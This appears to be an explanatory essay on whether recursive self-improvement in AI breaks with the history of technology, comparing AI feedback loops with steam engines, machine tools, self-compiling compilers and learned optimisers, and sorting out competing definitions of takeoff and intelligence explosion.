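# Is recursive self-improvement in AI a break from the history of technology?

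## What it would mean for self-improving AI to break with history

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a technology helps to improve itself, as when a language model writes part of the code for training the next model. The idea began in the 1960s as a thought experiment about machines that nobody could yet build. It has since become ordinary work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its Claude models. People who accept this still disagree about whether anything new has begun.

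Some people see recursive self-improvement in AI as a continuation of the history of technology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time." Compilers (programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions), search engines and code editors all helped engineers build the next round of software, and Karpathy puts language models in the same line. The software engineer Ramez Naam made the argument in 2010, in a passage quoted at length in *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020). Intel's engineers design chips on computers that run on Intel's chips, so a faster chip helps them design a faster one. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger.

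Economists call the technologies with the widest reach of this kind general-purpose technologies. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which became a journal article in 1995. It has three parts, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better and so cheaper for its users, and makes it easier for them to invent new products and processes. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples, though some lists go back to writing and the domestication of plants.

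A general-purpose technology does not, by definition, have to improve itself. But a technology that spreads to most sectors will normally reach the sector that makes it, and if it prompts inventions wherever it is used, it will prompt some there too. A feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to the same system later, is therefore close to what one should expect of any general-purpose technology. There are also precedents for a technology whose main effect is on research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) describe "inventions of methods of invention", such as the compound microscope, which make research more efficient. They find that generative AI has the features of both these inventions and general-purpose technologies.

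Those who see a break can accept all of this and still point out that, in every one of those loops, people did the work of getting from one generation of the tool to the next. A faster chip made Intel's engineers more productive, but they still had to design its successor, and their number was limited. An AI system that could do all of AI research would be the first technology able to produce its successor without people. Patel argued to Karpathy that a true replacement for a human worker differs in kind from earlier productivity tools "because it's labor itself", and compared it to adding ten billion people to the planet. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic, writes that he expects an AI able to develop its own successor would "utterly transform the economy".

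Karpathy replied that computers were labour too. They took over information processing that people used to do by hand, and economic growth carried on at about its old pace. His reply is fair as far as it goes. Machines have replaced particular kinds of work for centuries, so those who see a break have to defend the narrower claim that self-improving AI would replace everyone who designs the next machine, which no machine has done before.

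Good (1965) gave the oldest version of the argument for a break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

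### One term, three meanings

Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems, sorted recent uses of the term into three groups. Everyone they examined uses it to mean that models' abilities feed back to some degree into how models improve, but they differ on how much feedback the term requires.

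In the loosest sense of "recursive self-improvement", any feedback counts. The METR researchers attribute this usage to Karpathy, Patel, Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it "could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity".

A stricter usage reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. METR cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert as an example. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he says the loop must be closed, with models continuing to produce better models, and self-amplifying, with each generation bringing a bigger improvement than the last. It must also keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert thinks that models are already central to their own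 development but that friction will prevent such growth, which is why he calls the process "lossy".

Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They say this has not happened and is not inevitable.

How people use the term "RSI" doesn't always show what they expect to happen. Karpathy and Lambert both expect AI to speed up the work of AI engineers, and neither expects that to make progress take off. Yet Karpathy says that RSI has been going on for ages, while Lambert says that what is going on falls short of RSI. Patel uses the term loosely, as Karpathy does, but expects progress to take off.

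Cunningham and colleagues dealt with the muddle by giving up "RSI" as a technical term. A table near the start of their paper defines four things separately:

- *Feedback loops*: today's outputs become tomorrow's inputs. Most technologies arguably have them.
- *R&D automatability*: AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if no outside input grows, whether human labour or computing power.
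- *Intelligence explosion*: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is a mathematical idealisation, and many writers use the phrase more loosely for any very rapid rise driven by AI improving AI.

The term is too well established to drop. The least confusing convention is to use "RSI" for any process in which a technology's abilities help to improve it, and "full RSI" for when AI systems design and build their successors without needing people. According to Cunningham's survey of sixty years of such terms, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Clark similarly contrasts a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, with a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become steadily more productive.

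Even full RSI can be misunderstood. In a keynote published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that a company announcing its AI had built its own successor could mean very different things. At one end, a model proposes many small changes to the training recipe, software tests them automatically, and the company keeps those that work. Narayanan calls that "glorified hyperparameter search" (a hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training begins), and researchers have had similar tools for years. At the other end, the AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community, hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into better models. Narayanan is a leading advocate of treating AI as a "normal technology", but he thinks that framework is right only "unless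 and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as RSI.

### Four possible breaks

The phrase "a break with history" is about as vague as "RSI". It could refer to at least four different events, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Hardly anyone who has thought about the question believes that AI's feedback loop is the first in the history of technology. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI "has certainly exhibited feedback loops for a long time", and Naam's Intel example shows one in an older industry. Technology has always helped to build technology, but pointing this out only refutes a claim that few people make.

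**AI research no longer needs people.** This is what Favaro and Clark have in mind when they say that AI able to build itself would be a major development in the history of technology. It is unlikely to happen at one identifiable moment. The survey by Cunningham and colleagues includes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that show why. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first keep it producing without humans, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would make it more productive. AI research could reach adequacy, and count as full RSI in a literal sense, while still moving more slowly than people and AI working together. Employment would also be a poor guide to when AI can do the research alone, because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, slow adoption or regulation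 could keep people in research jobs after that point.

Eric Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, published in AI Prospects, describes AI progress as the work of many tools, each of which removes some friction from research and so helps to produce better tools. Removing one bottleneck (an input that limits the whole process however much the others grow) brings only incremental change, but removing all of them would bring a revolution. In this view, the last steps matter far more than the earlier ones, so the continuity camp could be right about every year until people stop being needed and wrong about the years after that.

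**The growth rate rises.** An acceleration here means a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Baily and colleagues use the light bulb to show how a technology can fail this test. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were adopting electric lighting. Once nearly all of them had it, the growth rate returned to where it had been, though output per hour stayed higher than it would otherwise have been.

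Whether AI breaks with history also depends on what is measured. Karpathy looks for AI's effect in gross domestic product, where neither computers nor smartphones left a visible bend, and expects growth of about 2 per cent a year to continue. Economists who write about "explosive growth" or a "singularity" mean much faster growth; Cunningham's survey cites thresholds of 20 per cent a year from William Nordhaus and 30 per cent from Tom Davidson. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about growth in the capabilities of AI systems, and they separate the narrow skills that help to improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could become much better at optimising its own training with little effect on the rest of the economy. People tracking GDP and people tracking AI benchmarks might then correctly report opposite findings.

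**Capability jumps.** A jump is a sudden gain that puts some measure many years ahead of its earlier trend. People often run this together with acceleration, since both make the future arrive early, but either can happen without the other. Take any measure of technical performance that starts at 100 and has been growing by 10 per cent a year:

| Year | Steady trend | Acceleration, no jump | Jump, no acceleration |
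|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 123 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 140 | 363 |
| 4 | 146 | 163 | 399 |
| 5 | 161 | 192 | 439 |
| 6 | 177 | 231 | 483 |

In the accelerating column, the growth rate rises by two percentage points each year, from 10 per cent to 20. No single year is startling, and even the sixth brings slightly less progress than two years did at the original rate. In the last column, the measure triples in year three, equivalent to more than eleven years of ordinary progress, and then returns to growing by 10 per cent a year. The jump looks like the bigger event for a long time, but if both patterns continue, the accelerating series overtakes the other in year twelve.

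The distinction between a jump and accelerating growth blurs when the acceleration is extreme. If the growth rate doubles every year, from 10 per cent to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, the fifth year alone delivers about ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. Anyone who measured once a year would record a jump. The two cases still differ in how much warning they give, because the doubling was visible in earlier years, whereas the first two years of the jump column show no sign of what happens in the third.

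In a 2018 definition reproduced in Cunningham's survey, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an enormous acceleration, though without a sudden jump. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than nine times the 2 per cent that Karpathy expects to continue.

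### How to measure a loop, and what to compare it with

Whether a feedback loop raises the growth rate depends on its strength, which economists measure with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1 per cent change in another causes, with everything else held fixed. If 10 per cent more researchers produce 5 per cent more discoveries, for example, the elasticity is about one half. For Cunningham and colleagues, whether acceleration sustains itself depends only on whether the loop as a whole has an elasticity above 1. They disagree with Good that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because such machines may still run into diminishing returns.

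A forecaster who distrusts such models can start from the historical record instead, but must choose a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the present one. Much of the disagreement between Karpathy and Patel comes from their different choices. Karpathy looked at the past two or three centuries, when growth stayed close to 2 per cent as railways, electricity and computers arrived, so a lasting rise to 20 per cent would be unprecedented. Patel looked at all of human history, in which growth rose from almost nothing to a few hundredths of a per cent after farming began, and then to 2 per cent after the Industrial Revolution, so another rise by a similarly large factor would have precedents.

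## How steam, machine tools and computers helped to improve themselves

Self-improvement can seem to follow from the definition of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is used in most productive work, and making and improving it is productive work, so it helps to improve itself. By this reasoning, an AI company that writes code with its own model is doing what engine builders and toolmakers did long ago.

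The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because "most" allows exceptions and the technology's own industry could be one, but that rarely matters in practice. A bigger weakness is that the argument treats "making and improving" as one activity. Making an engine means copying a known design, while improving it means finding a better one. A steam-powered factory that builds steam engines can sell them more cheaply, but each engine still burns as much coal as the one before.

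*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI in late 2008. In his opening post, Hanson defines the term "aids" so that tool A "aids" tool B if people use A when they improve B, which excludes a machine that only makes more copies of B.

Even this standard is easy to meet. Baily and colleagues, who use the light bulb as their example of an invention whose effect on growth fades, point out that nearly all human labour needs lighting, which includes designing light bulbs. Better bulbs must have helped somebody to design better bulbs, but an engineer who can already see the drawing board gains almost nothing from brighter light. Showing that a technology is widely used can therefore establish that a loop exists, but not how large it is. Judging its size requires looking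 at what the technology gave to its successors and what people still had to supply.

### Steam engines and the coal they burned

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands, and draining mines remained the main job of steam engines for decades. The engines kept deeper seams dry so that miners could dig coal from them, and some of that coal fuelled the engines.

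This loop mattered a good deal to the economy because cheaper coal made engines worth running in other places. But it only supplied the engines with fuel, and burning more coal did not improve Newcomen's design.

Cheap fuel could even weaken the reason to look for a better engine. A colliery could run a wasteful engine on coal too poor to sell, so Newcomen engines kept working at pitheads long after James Watt had invented a much more economical type. Demand for a better engine was strong where engines did not help to mine their own fuel. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in coal by sea, became some of Watt's best customers.

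The improvements to the steam engine came from people. Watt's main idea was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the steam engine a "macroinvention" and the many smaller advances that followed it "microinventions". As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb relate in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, some of these made the engine more efficient, and others, such as Robert Fulton's work on steam-powered shipping, put it to new uses.

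### Machine tools that cut parts for machine tools

Watt's engine also needed a cylinder round enough for a piston to fit closely, and at first nobody could make one. The cutters used to bore large iron castings tended to follow irregularities in the metal. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring mill whose cutting bar was supported at both ends, which kept it straight. Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, reported that one of Wilkinson's cylinders, fifty inches across, was nowhere off by more than the thickness of an old shilling. Wilkinson was soon using one of Watt's engines to blow air into his blast furnace.

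The two men's machines helped each other unequally. The boring mill aided the engine in Hanson's sense, since the engine could not have worked well without it. The engine helped Wilkinson produce more iron, which is useful to anyone who builds boring mills but doesn't help them work out how to build a better one.

Machine tools, which are power-driven machines that cut metal, can help to improve themselves more directly than steam engines can, because their quality depends on the accuracy of their own parts. A screw-cutting lathe guides its cutter with a long master screw, and any error in that screw reappears in every thread the lathe cuts. A better master screw lets the lathe cut better screws, including master screws for other lathes. Making machine tools therefore overlaps with improving them, since a more accurate copy of the same design is a better tool.

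Copying alone can't keep accuracy rising, however, because a machine passes on its own errors and usually adds more. Further gains require a way to make a part more accurate than the machine that cut it. Joseph Whitworth promoted such a method in about 1840 for flat surfaces, which toolmakers need as a reference for almost everything else. A worker scrapes three rough metal plates by hand until each fits against both of the others.

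Three plates are needed because a slightly domed plate can fit perfectly against a slightly hollow one. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the amounts by which the three plates bulge in the middle, with a hollow counting as a negative bulge. Two plates fit when the bulge of one equals the hollow of the other, so three good fits require *a* = −*b*, *b* = −*c* and *a* = −*c*. The first two equations give *a* = *c*. Since *a* also equals −*c*, all three must be zero. Workers also turn the plates against each other to catch twists, which these equations don't cover. The flatness came from somebody's idea about how to compare plates, and machines could then reproduce that flatness in thousands of other parts.

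*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963), the classic history of the American industry, describes a wider loop in which the industries that bought machine tools drove their improvement. Bicycle makers needed ball bearings, whose balls had to be hard, perfectly spherical and the same size, which only grinding could achieve. Bicycle production also led to new turret lathes, which hold several cutters on a revolving head, for shaping wheel hubs. Locomotive builders then used the same lathes to make crankpins. After 1900 the car industry became the toolmakers' largest customer, buying 25 to 30 per cent of their output.

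In this loop, manufacturers used existing tools to solve an awkward production problem, and the result was often a new tool that unrelated industries could use. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars have little in common as products, but their makers all had to cut metal in similar ways. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Different industries could even share a factory, as when Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut.

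People were involved at every step of the loop, from noticing the problem to designing the tool and seeing that it would suit another trade. Rosenberg complained that economists paid too much attention to dramatic breakthroughs and neglected "the cumulative impact of relatively small innovations", which mattered greatly in the design of machines. The machine tool industry, which had perhaps the most literal self-improvement of the nineteenth century, stayed fairly small throughout it. For most of the period few firms made only machine tools, and according to McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, they were not a large, independent industry in the United States until about 1900.

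### Computers that help to design chips

Computers contribute more directly to the design of their successors than steam engines or machine tools did. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. A large processor today has tens of billions. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do, and software turns the description into logic gates, places and connects them, and simulates the result before a factory makes anything. People have decided what the chip is for and how to divide it up, and have developed the factory processes, though machine learning has begun to take on some of this work.

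The contribution of faster computers is hard to estimate. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a thought experiment in which only the engineers' tools change. At the time, people commonly said that computing power doubled every eighteen months. Suppose that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed without learning how the machines worked. Yudkowsky guessed that "not all that much" would happen in either case, and that the next doubling might take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones.

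Those guesses imply that giving engineers faster computers speeds up progress very little. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, it doubles nearly seven times in ten years, so the 2018 computers would be about a hundred times as fast as the engineers' own. Shortening the doubling time to seventeen months makes progress about 6 per cent faster. The elasticity of the pace of progress (in doublings per year) with respect to the speed of the engineers' computers would then be only about 0.01.

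One reader objected that engineers could not possibly have simulated the latest chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky, who admitted he had no inside knowledge of Intel, replied that the company would simply have linked many old machines together. Neither had any measurements, but the objection reveals a flaw in the symmetrical guess. Each generation of chips is more complicated and takes more computing to design. Old computers might therefore slow progress badly, even if much faster ones hardly sped it up because engineers would still have to wait for factories and experiments. So even if chips could not have advanced without earlier chips, the loop may only have offset the rising difficulty of design rather than made progress accelerate.

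Yudkowsky imagined engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. With chips six doublings faster, they would think 64 times as fast, and their research would go 64 times as fast in calendar time. Yudkowsky didn't consider this a realistic forecast, but it shows how Intel differed, since better chips didn't make its engineers think faster.

### The loop that runs through customers

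A technology can improve through feedback even if nobody uses it to design its successor. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory of general-purpose technologies, the main feedback loop runs through the industries that buy the technology. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, an advance in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and those industries' inventions prompt the technology's makers to innovate further. Agrawal and colleagues regard this loop as the feature that distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

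The loop works largely through the prospect of profit. Suppose that a better electric motor would cost £10 million to develop, but factories as they stand would pay only £8 million extra for it. No motor company would develop it. If the factories reorganised their production around electric motors, the same improvement might be worth £12 million to them, and a company would develop it. But the factory owners may see no point in reorganising until the better motor exists. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, describe this as a coordination game with more than one stable outcome, since makers and users can encourage each other to invest or can each hold back because the other does.

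The loop is also slow because users have to do some inventing of their own. Agrawal and colleagues cite research finding that American hospitals took several years to see savings from electronic medical records. Hospitals in places with few health IT workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applied Rosenberg's analysis to computing and found that it worked well where the main customer is a technologist. The analysis failed in commercial computing, where most of the value lies, because the supplier's technical knowledge has to be combined with someone else's knowledge of business. Feedback is likely to be quickest where toolmakers are their own customers, as programmers are when they write programming tools.

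### Why Hanson expected bursts of improvement to run out

Hanson's definition of aid allows for cycles of any length, such as A aiding B, B aiding C, C aiding D, and D aiding A. In the opening post of his debate with Yudkowsky, he writes that when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly for a time. He calls these bursts "storms" and says that they usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

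He then asks what it would take to believe in UberTool, an imaginary company that improves a set of tools in secret, uses them to improve one another, and emerges only when it can outcompete most industries. The nearest real case he knows of is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His skilled team, years ahead of everyone else, developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968. The team's explicit aim was to build tools that would help it build better tools, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

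Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones normally come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If he is right, a small team can quickly use up its own insights and then has to wait for other people's.

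Hanson had made a related point in *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing list post. He observed that sharing ideas inside one head is much easier than sharing them with other people, yet most innovation comes from shared ideas because any one person invents so little compared with the whole economy. An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally. The economist Howard Baetjer took a similar view of ordinary machinery in *Capital as Embodied Knowledge* (2000). He argued that tools embody knowledge, but that this knowledge is scattered among many people who often can't put it into words, so improving the tools is a slow and social kind of learning.

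Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart had failed for a different reason. He argued that a computer might give its user a 10 per cent advantage on some problems, but it left much of the work unchanged, and "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". If every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, things might have gone differently. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that office workers with modern computers were only 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because a gain sustains self-improvement only if people can use it to make better tools.

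Yudkowsky seems clearly right on that last point, but it doesn't settle the larger disagreement. Hanson's theory predicts that Engelbart's team would fail because it was small, and Yudkowsky's predicts the same because the team's tools did not make anyone much better at inventing tools. The case therefore can't help much in choosing between the two theories.

Vinding extends the argument from a team to the whole economy. He is answering Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote in 2012 that when a machine intelligence improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". Vinding argues that people and their tools, taken together, have long done the same, and that the result has been continued growth without an explosion. New tools come out of a vast collection of existing ones, in which human ingenuity is one component, and some of those tools already do things that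 no person could, such as the calculations behind a modern engineering design.

The writer Ted Chiang makes a similar case about tools for thinking, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates. In a New Yorker essay quoted in Brain Networks Laboratory's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter* (2021), he argues that people are no more intelligent than they used to be but have a wider range of these tools, and that simple tools make it possible to create complex ones.

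This historical account is hard to dispute, but some of Vinding's evidence is weaker than it looks. He relies partly on Naam's point about Intel's slowing growth, which Naam extends to Google's revenue, workforce and stock of servers. A company can run short of new customers while its products keep improving as fast as ever, so its growth rate is a poor measure of how much its technology helps to improve itself.

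Vinding also questions whether human engineers are the main constraint on progress. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the new limits, so whether intelligence can explode would depend on whether the economy can. He may be right, but that depends on how much progress those agents could make before they reached the limits. We can't tell from the history of machines improving machines, because people were part of every case.

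### A compiler that compiles itself

Many compilers can translate their own source code into machine instructions. Compilers have done this for decades without runaway progress, which suggests that self-application alone is not enough to produce it. Rickard's *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* gives Go and Rust as examples. Engineers wrote the first Go compiler in C and the first Rust compiler in OCaml because no compiler for the new language existed yet. Both languages now have compilers written in the language itself.

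An optimising compiler also rearranges a program so that it does the same job faster. Suppose that engineers think of some new optimisations, add them to the compiler's source code, and feed that same source code through the compiler three times:

| Build | Compiled by | Optimisations it can apply | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old compiler | Old and new | Slow |
| 2 | Build 1 | Old and new | Fast |
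| 3 | Build 2 | Old and new | Fast, and identical to build 2 |

Build 1 contains the new optimisations but runs slowly because the old compiler, which produced it, could not apply them. Build 2 runs faster because Build 1 applied them when compiling it. Builds 1 and 2 follow the same rules, so they produce the same output from the same source code, and Build 3 is therefore no faster than Build 2. Engineers use this to check GCC, a widely used compiler, for bugs. The standard procedure for building GCC from scratch compiles it three times and compares the last two results, and a difference between them is a sign of a bug.

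An optimising compiler can improve itself, with nobody in between, by compiling its own code so that it runs faster. Yudkowsky compares this to a person with an income of $100,000 a year who buys one bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. Income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would compound only if the person kept buying bonds with the interest from earlier ones. The compiler can't compound its gain in this way, because running faster doesn't help it find an optimisation that its engineers left out.

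In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also considered an exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until it runs out of time. A faster version would get through more of them. Suppose that the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and that gains are proportional to the amount of searching. The next pass can search 20 per cent more, so the total gain becomes 1.2 × 20 = 24 per cent. The pass after that brings it to 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 per cent. Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before (20, then 4, then 0.8), so however many passes are run, the total never exceeds 25 per cent, which is only slightly more than the first pass achieved.

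Compilers have improved a great deal since the 1950s because people kept inventing new optimisations, each of which a compiler could then apply once to its own code.

A program that invents its own techniques would escape this limit, and Douglas Lenat built one in the 1980s. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could change other heuristics and themselves. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a person before. Eurisko could rewrite any part of itself, but that did not make it good at choosing what to write. It stalled too, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky argues that each improvement led to too few further ones because the program lacked the kind of abstract insight that guides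 a human search. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation more plausible. That explanation led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give computers a huge store of everyday knowledge.

### Inventing a method of inventing

Hybrid corn is another well-known example of an invention that, like the microscope, made research more productive. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing." Breeders had found a way to cross inbred lines of corn so that the offspring gave higher yields, but no single hybrid suited every climate and soil, so they had to repeat the method to produce a good hybrid for each area. Farmers in the American South got theirs years after those in Iowa, partly because breeders turned to the South later.

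Corn breeding had a loop in it, since breeders could use their best lines as parents for the next round, but better corn did not make anyone better at breeding corn. Likewise, the microscope transformed biology and medicine but did much less to improve the design of microscopes. Most of the benefit of both inventions went to fields other than their own, although they are natural comparisons for AI that does research.

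Baily and colleagues expect an invention like the microscope to bring a sustained increase in productivity growth because it lowers the cost of research. But the increase may not last. Once every laboratory has a microscope, adopting microscopes stops adding to growth, as happened with light bulbs. And if discoveries keep getting harder to make, even a permanently more productive laboratory may not keep growth higher.

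A lasting effect is easier to understand if the tool becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) shows how this can happen, using a model that treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. A researcher who knows ten things can form about a thousand combinations, and one who knows twenty can form more than a million. Nearly all are worthless, so the hard part is finding the good ones. "Meta technologies" such as microscopes, X-ray crystallography and now AI help with the search.

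In the model, the amount of knowledge one researcher can draw on equals the total stock raised to some power below 1. If the stock is 10,000 ideas and the power is 0.5, the researcher can reach 100 of them. A better search tool that raised the power to 0.6 would let the researcher reach about 250, or two and a half times as many. Unlike the advantage of a light bulb, the tool's advantage grows with the stock of knowledge. At a million ideas, the same tool gives access to about 4,000 instead of 1,000, or four times as many.

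A technology can be general-purpose, meaning useful across the economy, and do almost nothing directly to help people invent better versions of it. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of general-purpose technologies, adapted from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, that includes the three-masted sailing ship. Ships helped production by bringing shipyards timber and hemp from abroad, and the profits of long-distance trade gave people a reason to want better ships. The ship also led to the joint-stock company, which financed large trading voyages. But it did little to help a shipwright design a hull, beyond showing how the last one had performed at sea.

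Printing is also on the list, and its direct loop was stronger, since printers could learn their trade from printed manuals such as the one Joseph Moxon began to publish in 1683. But the list leaves out machine tools, which have long been used to cut parts for better machine tools, and nobody would add the self-compiling compiler. Knowing that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore tells us very little about how strongly it acts on its own design.

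## How machine learning models have been used to build better models

Many examples support Karpathy's claim that AI has been improving itself for a long time. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems that would use evolution to improve both their solutions and the learning procedure that found them. Since then, researchers have automated more and more of the work of building models. The table lists eight kinds of help, roughly in order of how much of that work they take over.

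| Kind of help | What the machine receives | What it produces | What passes to later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | Code that computes a model's error | How the error changes with each adjustable number | Nothing learned, only the software |
| Automated search | A menu of settings or designs, and a score | The best-scoring combination | A design |
| Learned optimisers | The output of automatic differentiation | Changes to a model's adjustable numbers | A training rule |
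| Distillation and synthetic data | Questions or examples | Answers to learn from | Training data |
| AI feedback | Pairs of answers and written criteria | A verdict on which is better | A training signal |
| Chip and algorithm design | A specification and an automatic test | A chip layout or a faster program | Cheaper computation |
| Agents that edit their own code | Their code and a record of their failures | Rewritten code | A changed agent |
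| Agents that run experiments | A codebase, a score and a budget | A tested improvement | Better code or training methods |

In all eight cases, people chose the goal, usually by defining a score that a computer could calculate. The results from before 2025 are of historical interest, because they came from models far weaker than today's.

### Calculus, settings and training rules

A neural network contains weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. The training program determines which way to move a weight by calculating a slope, which is how much the error changes relative to a small change in the weight. Suppose a model with a single weight *w* predicts 2*w* when the right answer is 5, and the error is the square of the difference. If *w* is 3, the prediction is 6 and the error is 1. The slope is 4, so raising *w* by 0.01 would add about 0.04 to the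 error, and training should lower *w*.

Researchers used to derive formulas for these slopes by hand for each new type of network. Automatic differentiation splits the calculation into simple steps with known slopes and combines them using the chain rule from calculus. It finds every slope with a few times the computation needed to calculate the error once, however many weights there are. Drexler, writing in AI Prospects, credits Theano and later software of this kind with making neural networks, once a specialised practice, widely accessible, though he gives no figure for the gain. Automatic differentiation doesn't use a trained model, so it doesn't improve as models improve.

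Engineers can use automated search to choose some of a model's settings before training begins. The simplest method trains a model for every combination of settings. Drexler notes that using earlier results to pick the next trial often cuts the computation needed about tenfold.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a neural network to search for designs for other networks. It proposed designs, a program trained each one and measured its accuracy, and the accuracy served as a reward that improved later proposals. The best of 12,800 designs misclassified 3.65 per cent of the images in a standard test called CIFAR-10. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best network of a similar type, and it ran 5 per cent faster.

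Zhou, Yang and colleagues point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that automated search normally starts afresh on each problem rather than building on the system it found for the last one. Some programs, however, use earlier problems to learn where to start searching.

An optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into changes in the weights. Most engineers use an optimiser written by people, such as Adam. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small neural network to act as the optimiser. It reduced errors faster than the usual rules on problems like those it had been trained on, such as training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. It stopped working when the researchers changed the mathematical function inside the units of the networks it was training.

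*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports a learned optimiser that beat hand-written rules in wall-clock time on its target tasks. A learned optimiser is itself a neural network, so another learned optimiser can train it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes one that could train new learned optimisers from scratch, and compares it to a compiler that compiles itself.

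In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) then removed hand-written optimisers from the process. They started with ten random optimisers, which trained one another badly or not at all. About every three hours, a program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one. As the optimisers improved, they trained one another faster. After ten days on a cluster with half a million processor cores, the optimisers beat Adam on the kinds of task used in training, even when Adam's step size had been tuned separately for each task.

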